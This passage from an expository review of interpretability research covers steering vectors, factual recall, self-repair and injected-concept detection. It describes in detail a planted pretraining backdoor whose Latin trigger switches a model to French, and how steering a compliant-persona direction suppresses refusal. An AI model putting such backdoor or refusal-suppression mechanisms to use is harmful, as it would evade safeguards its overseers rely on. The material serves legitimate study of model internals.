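Each term of the sum stands for one pair of features. The vector $v_k$ is the direction of the source feature, and $v_k \cdot \theta$ measures how far the added vector points along it. The function $f_k$ is a gate that turns this number into a strength, and $u_k$ is the direction of the target feature. The last term, $\epsilon(\theta)$, is whatever the $m$ pairs do not capture, which Mack describes as the "truly deep" part of the slice.

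Without the error term, this is almost the formula for a single MLP. The proposal is that many layers of attention and MLPs reduce to the same form when one looks only at the input at layer $s$ and the output at layer $t$.

To see why circuits at different depths should each add a term, take a slice from layer 10 to layer 20 with a gate in layer 14 that reads direction $w$, has threshold setting $b$ and writes direction $u$. Let $h$ be the stream that reaches the gate in an ordinary run. If nothing on the way alters the added vector, the gate now receives $h + R\theta$, and its output changes by

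$$\big[\sigma(w \cdot h + b + R\, w \cdot \theta) - \sigma(w \cdot h + b)\big]\, u$$

For any one prompt, $w \cdot h + b$ is a fixed number, so the bracket depends on $\theta$ only through $w \cdot \theta$. Averaging over prompts smooths the threshold, but the result still depends on $\theta$ only through $w \cdot \theta$. This gives one term of the equation, with $v$ pointing along $w$.

The gate's output then stays in the stream until layer 20. The stream also carries the added vector past the first gate, so a second gate in layer 17 can read the same vector and add its own output to the total. If the second gate does not respond to the first gate's output, the interaction term between them is zero and the two changes add. The equation therefore has the same form whichever layers the gates are in.

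A gate before layer 10 has already run when the vector is added, and a gate after layer 20 has not yet written anything, so neither adds a term. Researchers rarely know in advance where the gate for a behaviour lies, which is a reason to choose a deep slice. But the derivation assumes that the added vector reaches every gate intact, that each gate's output survives to layer $t$, that normalisation rescales little, and that the gates do not affect one another. These assumptions become less plausible as the slice gets deeper. Mack notes that a very deep network may erase directions in the stream and reuse them.

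### Deep circuits that fit the equation

Many multi-step circuits fit the sum exactly and so contribute nothing to $\epsilon$, even though $\epsilon$ is described as the "truly deep" part. Let $x$ be the strength of the added vector along some direction. Suppose one gate computes $y = \max(0, x - 1)$ and a later gate takes $y and computes $\max(0, 2y - 1)$. Together they compute $\max(0, 2x - 3)$, which is a single gate that opens when $x$ passes 1.5.

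In a longer chain, if each step depends only on the one before, the final output is still a function of one number and takes up one term. If the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin had no other inputs, the equation would show one gate that reads "Dallas" and writes "Austin".

The effect of depth shows when a later gate combines an earlier gate's output with something else. Suppose the second gate computes $\max(0, y + z - 1)$, where $z$ is the strength along another direction. While $x$ is below 1, the gate opens at $z = 1$. Once $x$ exceeds 1, it opens at $z = 2 - x$. The boundary between off and on therefore has a corner, whereas a gate that depends on a single direction switches on along a complete straight line. No finite sum of such gates reproduces the corner exactly, so the mismatch is part of $\epsilon$.

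A long enough sum can still come as close as one likes over a limited range, because a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The proposal is therefore substantial only if a modest number of pairs leaves a small error. Even then, the small error would not establish that one gate lies between source and target, which researchers can only find out by looking inside the slice.

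### Why a linear fit cannot identify the features

A simpler approach would be to treat the slice as linear. For a small enough added vector, $\Delta(\theta)$ is approximately $RJ\theta$, where the Jacobian matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each coordinate at layer $t$ changes with each coordinate at layer $s$. One could then split $J$ into rank-one pieces $u_k v_k^{\top}$, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.

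Unfortunately, a matrix can split in many ways. The identity matrix in two dimensions shows this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

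The first split has features along the two axes, and the second has features at 45 degrees to them. Any other pair of perpendicular directions works equally well, and measuring the matrix cannot reveal which pair the model uses. This example is quite realistic for a residual network, because the stream carries the added vector forward to layer $t$ and so contributes an identity matrix to $J$.

When the pieces have different strengths, singular value decomposition gives a unique split into perpendicular directions. But this split is only correct if the true features are perpendicular. Suppose two equally strong features have input directions 60 degrees apart and perpendicular outputs. The decomposition returns the direction halfway between the inputs and the direction perpendicular to that, neither of which is a feature. The decomposition also can't return more directions than the stream has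 dimensions, although a model can use more through superposition.

A nonlinear gate makes the two cases distinguishable. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the vector $(1, 0)$ is added and each feature's reading then passes through $\max(0, x - 0.8)$. If the features lie along the axes, the first gate receives 1 and outputs 0.2. If they lie at 45 degrees, each gate receives 0.71, which is below the threshold, so both output 0. Rotating the added vector shows where the gates point, since each responds only when the vector is near its own direction.

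The same information is present in the higher derivatives of $\Delta$, which a linear fit ignores. Mack cites a theoretical result that for a stream of $d$ dimensions, second derivatives can identify on the order of $d^{1.5}$ randomly oriented features, provided that the equation holds. The version Mack preferred uses an exponential gate, for which no such guarantee is known. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) restates its fitted form, which in the notation used here is

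$$\hat{\Delta}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k \big(e^{v_k \cdot \theta} - 1\big)\, u_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of each pair. Since $e^x - 1 = x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + \dots$, this gate has derivatives of every order for the fit to match. Its shape is a mathematical convenience, since MLP neurons do not compute exponentials like this.

Even a method that identifies directions correctly may find several for one concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour. A successful steering vector is therefore weak evidence for any particular $v_k$. This doesn't contradict the identifiability argument, which uses the whole change at layer $t$ and not just the resulting behaviour.

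### What the experiments left unmeasured

In Mack's experiments, fits with nonlinear gates found directions that generalised better to new prompts than those found by linear fits, and many distinct input directions produced the same behaviour. The first result is expected if features are not perpendicular. It is much weaker evidence that one layer of gates is enough, because a linear fit would also do poorly on a slice with several gates in series.

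Mack cautioned that the learned target directions may be side effects of an action feature rather than the feature itself, and that a slice that is too deep may contain enough truly deep computation to spoil the approximation. Mack also considered only which behaviours a change at layer $s$ can trigger, even if the model never triggers them from there in ordinary use.

The results don't include the size of $\epsilon$, and none of the later studies discussed below measured it. Good steering vectors don't establish its size, because finding them only requires that the error leave the strongest terms recognisable. Mack points to theorems under which recovery works despite structured errors. *Beyond Linear Steering* used the method as a baseline for controlling models, which also tests the input directions rather than the fit.

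The error would be hard to measure properly. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every feature, so it opens few gates. A fit with one hidden layer could look accurate on such vectors without capturing any interesting circuit. A fair test would use vectors that open gates, both singly and in combination, and check how quickly the error falls as the fit gains more pairs. Without such a test, the best available evidence comes from tracing individual circuits of the kinds in Mack's table.

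### A trigger that switches language

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the backdoor example in detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. During pretraining, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French after three particular Latin words, which make up nine tokens.

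The researchers measured the model's preference for French as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. They then patched individual activations from the first run into the second to see how much of the preference returned.

The circuit has three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token position. No head there accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%. Shuffling the nine tokens reduced the effect of every tested head to nearly zero. The order of whole words mattered much less. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time when the word order was completely reversed. This suggests that heads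 first recognise each word and then add the words together in the residual stream, where order does not affect the sum.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position. Replacing the stream there with its corrupted version at any single layer eliminates the switch to French. No MLP in this range made a positive contribution when restored alone. Classifiers trained to distinguish French from English labelled the stream as English through most of the middle and late layers, although the French signal was already there. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal lies in directions perpendicular to the model's ordinary representation of French. They acknowledge that the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the evidence for the signal's direction is weaker than the causal evidence for its presence.

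Finally, the MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into French logits and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. The attention sublayer in layer 17 accounts for another 22%, but this figure varies widely between prompts, and further tests did not establish what the sublayer does.

If the source feature is "the trigger is present", one step of gating explains most of the behaviour. Early layers write the feature by layer 7 and the last MLP reads it 24 layers later, much as Mack's principle predicts. That step consists of many gates in parallel, because the MLP has thousands of neurons. If the circuit starts from the Latin words, one step is not enough, because the heads must first recognise the sequence.

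Restoring a single MLP in the middle layers usually made the output 5 to 20% less French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the restored MLP and its corrupted surroundings. This weakens the evidence that nothing happens in those layers, because a test with that bias could miss small positive contributions, or a chain in which several MLPs have to change together.

Because the gate comes late, a slice from layer 10 to layer 20 in Mack's method would contain the signal but not the gate that turns it into French. The fit would therefore show no term linking the trigger to the behaviour it causes. The study covers one model and one trigger from pretraining, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that backdoors introduced in other ways may work differently.

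### Refusal from source to target

Mack's most detailed example is refusal. Refusal can be a source-to-target circuit only if the model represents harm and refusal separately, and the steering experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* indicated that it does. The same researchers report that a model may judge an instruction harmless and refuse it anyway. Refusal must therefore also have sources other than harm, as Reblitz-Richardson's patching results also indicate.

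*HARC* (2026) found the two directions closely coupled in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in its late layers, and found the same structure in five model families. A vector that strengthens one direction in the middle layers will therefore tend to strengthen the other, so steering there cannot easily show whether the model has already converted harm into refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes safety failures in languages with little training data to models not acting on harm that they do represent. On that account, the source feature is present but the conversion fails.

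In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) study what happens after the conversion. They added a refusal steering vector to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and estimated how much of its effect travels along each connection between later components. Roughly 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, that was 900 of 8,790 connections.

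Most of the strongest connections led into the values that attention heads carry between positions, into MLPs, or directly to the output. Very few led into the parts of heads that determine where to attend. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention patterns as they were without steering, steering performance dropped by only 8.83%. By contrast, for the disguised bomb request in Claude 3.5 Haiku, freezing attention reversed the effect of an intervention.

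Since freezing attention had so little effect here, the gates that respond to the refusal vector are probably in the MLPs. The experiment does not establish how many of them operate in series. A circuit of 900 connections could contain many MLPs that feed one another or many that work in parallel. Researchers could test this by letting each MLP respond to the steering vector while preventing changes in other MLPs' outputs from reaching it. If steering still worked, one step of gating would be enough.

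Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors built by three different methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more and were largely interchangeable. This supports Mack's finding that many input directions can lead to the same behaviour, and suggests that they do so through shared circuits.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* provides better evidence for a second gate. It examined a direction associated with a compliant persona. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a strong signal along this direction prevented the model from expressing refusal. Reinforcing the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but reinforcing it in the late layers partly did. Removing the persona direction from the residual stream at layer 20 brought refusal back to nearly its normal rate,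 while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

The persona and refusal directions have cosines of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona signal does not simply cancel the refusal signal. Some late component must respond to both. This does not fit a sum of one-direction gates, because the second gate combines the first gate's output with another input. One gate might still describe how a slice ending before layer 20 converts harm into a refusal signal, but getting from a harmful request to an actual refusal seems to need at least two. The study used artificially strong persona signals, and it identified a direction but not the components that respond to it.

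### Where linear predictions of steering fail

Many uses of steering vectors assume that the whole slice is linear, which is a stronger simplification than Mack's. If the slice were linear, doubling a vector would double its effect, and the effects of two vectors would add. Thresholds break both rules. At $x = 0.6$, the gate $\max(0, x - 1)$ has a slope of zero, so under a linear approximation at that point, no added vector would have any effect. But adding 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.6.

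The effect of a steering vector may also vary from one input to the next. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single linear direction approximates the behaviour poorly. These are correlations across datasets, so they don't show which nonlinear step in the model causes the unreliability.

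A controlled experiment shows one such step. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit at layer 12 without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the new state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another.

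Flipping the same bit has different consequences depending on the next move. The edited direction alone therefore can't predict the result, and a quantity like $\Delta$, which averages over prompts, would hide much of what the edit does. The two sets of rules also led to different circuits. Under the first, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. Under the second, no component the researchers tested removed more than 24%.

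Shih and colleagues then tested ordinary steering vectors on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts containing scrambled ones. Copying the activations from the correct prompt into every layer from the steering layer onward produced the right answer every time, so they used this as the reference. The steering vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vectors were much longer than the typical difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at that layer, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. When the vectors were scaled down to the length of that difference, their effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7% of the reference.

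A linear response would give much the same numbers, so they are weak evidence of a threshold that only a large vector can cross. Dividing 54% by 77 gives 0.7%, the value Shih and colleagues measured in Qwen. For Llama the same calculation gives 3.2%, about twice the measured value, so the response there is somewhat nonlinear. Copying the natural activation at the steering layer alone is a more informative test, and it had almost no effect in either model. The steering vectors therefore changed the answer without recreating the state that the model itself uses at that point. Mack's approach can thus find a circuit that responds to strong artificial input but plays little part in normal operation.

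A change made at one layer may not persist through later layers either. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a single layer changed the represented concept at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and did not affect behaviour. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the change lasted to the output. They suggest that the model repairs itself. This fits Mack's view that some effects fade, but the steering direction came from a probe that could accurately read a meaningful concept, so a feature can be recognisable without persisting.

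Even when an effect persists, it may change form between layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning at different layers to improve reasoning. One layer after an early vector was added, the shift in the stream was nearly uniform, and it remained at least partly coherent in later layers. Yet there it was almost perpendicular to the steering vectors trained at those layers. The early vectors must therefore work through different mechanisms from the later ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed direction stays in the stream until a late gate acts on it.

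Shih and colleagues got a result closer to the simple picture when they added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Its task-specific effect disappeared if they subtracted it early and survived only if they subtracted it late in the network. Later computation therefore still depended on the original vector, because the layers in between had not turned it into a task signal that could persist without it. At those late layers, though, unrelated vectors of the same size also began to affect the answer.

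Concepts can likewise be present long before they are in a form that the output matrix can use. In Gemma-2-2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a nonlinear probe identified concepts in a family called "sequence" with over 90% accuracy by layer 5, while the logit lens had zero accuracy until layer 18. The logit lens only tests for alignment with the output, so the concepts may already have been encoded linearly in another direction, and a purely linear step could then have mapped them to the output direction. The nonlinear probe might also have computed the concepts from simpler features before the model did.

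## Recalling a fact as a sum of separate contributions

Factual recall is the simplest task on which researchers have tested whether a model answers by adding up separate contributions. The prompt names a subject and a relation, as in "England has the capital city of", and the model must supply "London". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) proposed that models can do this by adding the outputs of separate components, none of which needs to look up the combination of England and capital. Some components raise the logits of things associated with England, such as "English", "football" and "London". Others raise the logits of cities in general, and "London" ends up with the highest logit because both groups raise it.

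### Two wrong answers that sum to a right one

A small table with invented logits shows how this works when there are only four possible tokens:

| Next token | From the subject | From the relation | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 78% |
| English | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 | 11% |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

The subject's contribution alone would make "English" the top answer, and the relation's contribution alone would make it "Paris". Only the sum picks London.

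The softmax gives each token a weight of $e$ raised to its logit, so adding logits multiplies weights. The subject and the relation each multiply London's weight by about 12, or about 148 together, while the weights of "English" and "Paris" are each multiplied only once, by about 20. The two contributions to London therefore add in its logit, where the interaction term is zero, but interact in its probability. That probability is 25% with neither contribution, 36% with either one alone and 78% with both, an interaction of 32 percentage points.

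A full vocabulary makes the contrast sharper. If 50,000 other tokens have a logit of 0, one contribution of 8 gives a token a probability of about 6%, and two such contributions give it more than 99%. The output then behaves much like a logical AND, although no gate in the model computes one. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant of 1.5 favours "false", so the model answers "true" only for multiples of 6.

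This AND takes effect after the last layer, so it cannot be a step in a longer computation. For a later component to use England's capital, the model would need an actual AND gate that reads the London direction. An additive account of the answer therefore doesn't explain how a model answers two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another.

### The evidence from Pythia

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, including ten prompts about capitals, and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They then used direct logit attribution, splitting each head's contribution by the token positions it came from. They call a head a subject head if, on average, more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer comes from the subject's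 tokens as from the relation's tokens. A relation head has the reverse pattern, and mixed heads fall in between.

| Components | What they mainly raise | Share of top ten heads | Share of the right answer's logit | Probability of the right capital without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the subject | 37% | 18% | 9% |
| Relation heads | Answers of the requested type | 33% | 24% | 1.3% |
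| Mixed heads | Both | 30% | 27% | 7% |
| MLPs | Answers of the requested type | – | 30% | 1.1% |

The logit shares leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit. The last column gives the typical probability of the right answer (a geometric mean), calculated from the reported losses. It is 24% for the intact model. To get these losses, the researchers removed only each group's direct contribution to the output.

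On the England prompt, the strongest relation head raised "city", "cities" and similar words most. London came eighth, with Paris and Delhi further down. Subject heads could also raise words that did not fit the question. One raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country. A mixed head adds both kinds of contribution. When the prompt asked for the country of the Colosseum, one mixed head raised "Italy" by 0.96 through the subject's tokens and by 0.30 through the relation's.

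These sums alone do not show that the contributions arise independently, since attribution would divide London's logit among the heads even if every head needed both the subject and the relation to produce its output. To test for independence, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs for a different subject. For questions about sports, this did not hurt performance on average. For questions about countries, the gap between the right answer and the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

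The contributions were less clearly independent in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One head that attended only to the relation favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head favoured the same sports for every player. An earlier head had evidently copied information about the player to the relation's position, so the relation head's contribution also depended on the player.

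The additive account also covers only the later part of the computation. Earlier work found that early MLPs add known facts about a subject to its last token, before the model processes the words that specify which fact to recall. A subject head can read "London" from the England token only because those layers have already put it there. The sum therefore describes how the model selects among facts it has already looked up.

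### Later tests of whether the contributions add

Additive recall remains a standard description, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as an established part of the mechanism. But the architecture permits other solutions. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model with a single attention layer in which one head writes the sum of all attributes of the requested type and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), by contrast, the subject's vector holds several answers and a nonlinear step selects one according to the relation. Either an MLP or a set of heads can make that selection, with each head attending to the subject only for its own relation. Experiments on trained models are needed to determine which of these solutions the models use.

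The most direct test so far concerns facts that change over time. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) prompted four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with text such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year can influence the answer by two routes. The subject's tokens can attend to the year in the early and middle layers, which gives the model a representation of Ronaldo as of 2010. The final token can also attend to the year directly from the middle layers onward.

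The researchers blocked attention to the year from all later positions, then reopened the subject route, the direct route, or both. They measured the logit of the right answer minus that of an answer for another year. In three models, the gains from the separate routes summed to within 5% of the gain from both together. In the fourth, a distilled DeepSeek model, the sum fell 7% short, so the interaction term is small in all four. Both routes helped on 73 to 82% of the questions where at least one did, and together they produced 69 to 90% of the year's full effect. The subject route contributed more for questions about who held an office, and in every model the direct route had a larger share for questions about sports teams.

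Within each route, though, the model combines information nonlinearly. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only what the final token reads from the year, the MLPs' response at that position restored 37 to 49% of the difference between the two runs. With those MLPs' outputs held fixed, the transfer restored at most 1%, so gates must convert the year into a preference for an answer. On the subject route, the average shift that a year causes in other subjects' representations reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the year and the name must interact before the answer forms.

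The relation also controlled where heads attended. Changing it redistributed attention to the subject among the heads in every layer, much more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues then selected the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation and removed what they read from the subject. This changed the model's top token in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for random heads with similar contributions. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of heads whose attention clearly depended on the relation, and considered them relatively unimportant. If the relation sets a head's attention weight and the subject sets the value it carries, the effects of the relation and the subject interact. Differences in models and prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Niwa and colleagues used one English prompt format and only questions that the models answered correctly.

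### Self-repair

The obvious way to check an additive account is to remove components, but the effect of removing a component can differ from its contribution. The rest of the network may change in ways that partly compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one during factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's outputs from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, this lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though the replacement could also have disrupted later layers. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, changes in later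 layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

The compensation came from two sources. Later attention layers sometimes contributed more, as layer 20 did when the researchers removed layer 18. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less after a layer promoting that answer was removed. The model repaired itself this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

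These two kinds of compensation can affect additivity differently. Suppose heads A and B raise a logit by 4 and 2, and a later MLP cancels half of whatever they write. Removing A lowers the logit by 2, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. The effects still add, although each is half the head's direct contribution. Now suppose A raises the logit by 4 and B is a backup that supplies 3 only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the logit by 1, removing B changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 4. Ablation then shows an interaction of 3 logits, even though only A contributed in the ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation was roughly proportional to the lost contribution. Either arrangement could produce that pattern, and removing one layer at a time cannot distinguish them.

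In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models, using up to a million tokens of general text. They defined self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the right answer's logit.

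Part of the repair requires no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $D$ is the head's direct contribution, and $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after its removal, the logit changes by about

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

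If the logit is 15, the contribution is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as rough.

Measuring the gap between two answers' logits removes most of this distortion. Suppose the closest competing answer in the example has a logit of 13 and the head contributes nothing to it. Removing the head then shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.53, and this drop of 0.47 is close to the head's contribution of 0.5. For the same reason, Oskin (2026) recommends measuring this gap in *Through the Looking Glass*.

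Neurons account for another part of the repair. In the Llama-7B model, Rushing and Nanda removed one late head on the tokens where it contributed most. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron among the final MLP's 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. Many of these neurons had been cancelling part of the head's output and stopped when the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

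Rushing and Nanda suggest that some components may work on whatever part of the prediction is still unfinished. A later head would then take over a task because an earlier head had not completed it. In support of this idea, some heads contributed less when they added the head's own output to its input. But heads that perform basic operations, such as induction heads, did not seem to have backups. Some self-repair may also only reflect the unnatural state that ablation creates.

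Partial cancellation also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The researchers then rescaled the earlier layer's output as it entered the next layer. Doubling it strengthened the opposition, and removing it made the next layer's output point partly in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers.

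The next layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write candidate features and the layers after them remove the unsuitable ones, but they have not tested this directly. They measured whole layers rather than the logits of particular answers, so their results do not show how much of a recalled fact the next layer cancels. The results do make it risky to assume that a feature stays in the residual stream just because a layer wrote it there.

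Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, limits what ablation can establish about factual recall. Chughtai and colleagues avoided it by removing only each group's direct contribution to the output. But this holds all later components fixed, so the effects on the logits add almost automatically. Their ablations therefore show that each group matters to the answer, but not that the groups work independently. Full ablation allows later components to change in response, but it measures the behaviour of a damaged model.

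Backup is somewhat less of a concern in the two-route experiment. If either route had compensated when the other was blocked, the separate gains would have summed to clearly more than the joint gain. In three models the two were nearly equal, and in the DeepSeek model the sum was smaller. This is good evidence against large-scale backup between the routes, though individual heads within a route may still compensate for one another.

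### How many components one prediction needs

The additive account would be of limited use if every answer were the sum of thousands of small contributions. Oskin examined whether this is the case in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, counting each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component, 46,080 in all. The model made the predictions on ordinary web text and gave each a probability of at least 30%.

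The number of components needed depends heavily on whether opposing contributions can cancel. Suppose three components contribute 4, 3 and 3 to a logit, and 2,000 others contribute 0.01 each, half of them positive and half negative. The small contributions cancel, so the first three components supply the entire net contribution of 10. Ignoring the signs raises the total to 30, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,703 components. In Oskin's model, ignoring the signs raised the median from 53 components to 23,971.

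| Question | Median number of components |
|---|---|
| How many supply 90% of the net contribution? | 53 |
| How many of the largest must one remove to change the prediction? | 13 |
| How many are enough, with all others at that position set to zero? | 8 |
| How many does the prediction draw on, directly or through other components? | 736 |

The second figure covers only the 73% of predictions that changed when Oskin removed some number of the largest contributors. Removing leading components lowered the logit by only 42 to 50% of what they had contributed, which is consistent with self-repair.

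The third figure comes from a search that is given the right token and looks for a small set of components that still produces it. Sets of eight random components never reproduced the prediction in 115 cases, and the eight largest direct contributors did so in only 7% of cases. Large contributors often fail without the components that supply their inputs, so the search restores those components as needed. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16.

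These sets are not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, the search usually found another set of similar size, and about a fifth of the time the two sets shared no components. Finding one small set that works therefore does not show that the model relies on that particular set.

Individual contributors also rarely favour only the right token. They tend to promote groups of related tokens, such as first names or units of measurement. A typical contributor's output had a cosine of 0.07 with the direction that would favour the right token, and the strongest had about 0.16, while the sum of their outputs reached 0.45. Oskin also compared contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different predictions. The losing token nearly always kept a positive net contribution, but the winning token received a larger one. The same happens in factual recall, where Paris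 can still receive positive contributions when the model predicts London.

Even so, the eight components are only part of the computation. Oskin zeroed components only at the position where the model makes its prediction, and the full network still processed the rest of the text. In the same test on the England prompt, the early MLPs that add "London" to the England token would keep working, but the count would not include them.

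## How a model notices an injected concept

In factual recall, separate contributions add up at the model's output. Contributions can also add up earlier, at the input of a gate, in which case their effects on the output may not add up. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit of this kind in a model that can sometimes detect when a researcher has added a vector to its residual stream. Many features respond to the vector just after it enters, and far fewer gates in later layers respond to those features.

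### The task

The experiment follows the design in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, the researcher adds a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream. When the vector was added at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey did not look for the mechanism, and warned that it could be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized".

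Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, notices injected concepts. For each of 500 concepts, they recorded the residual stream at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They added four times the resulting vector at layer 37 and had another language model judge the replies. Gemma reported an injection in 38% of injection trials on average, and never in trials without one. It detected 55 of the concepts, including garlic and trees, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, including silk and mirrors.

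Detection means saying that there is an injected thought, and identification means naming the right concept. To measure identification separately, the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and let the model finish it. Identification is easier to explain, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. But the vector has no obvious connection to the word "Yes", so some component has to turn an unusual state into a report.

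A single direction that makes the model say yes cannot explain every detection of an injected concept. If concept vectors triggered detection only by leaning toward such a direction, reversing a vector should reverse its effect. Researchers tested this by steering the model with the difference between two concept vectors, then with the same difference reversed. Both versions triggered detection 23.3% of the time for pairs of easily detected concepts and 3.2% of the time for pairs of poorly detected ones.

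### Gates and evidence carriers

No attention head seemed to matter much by itself, and ablating whole attention sublayers had little effect. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. It was also the only component that clearly raised detection when the researchers copied its output from runs with an injection into runs without one.

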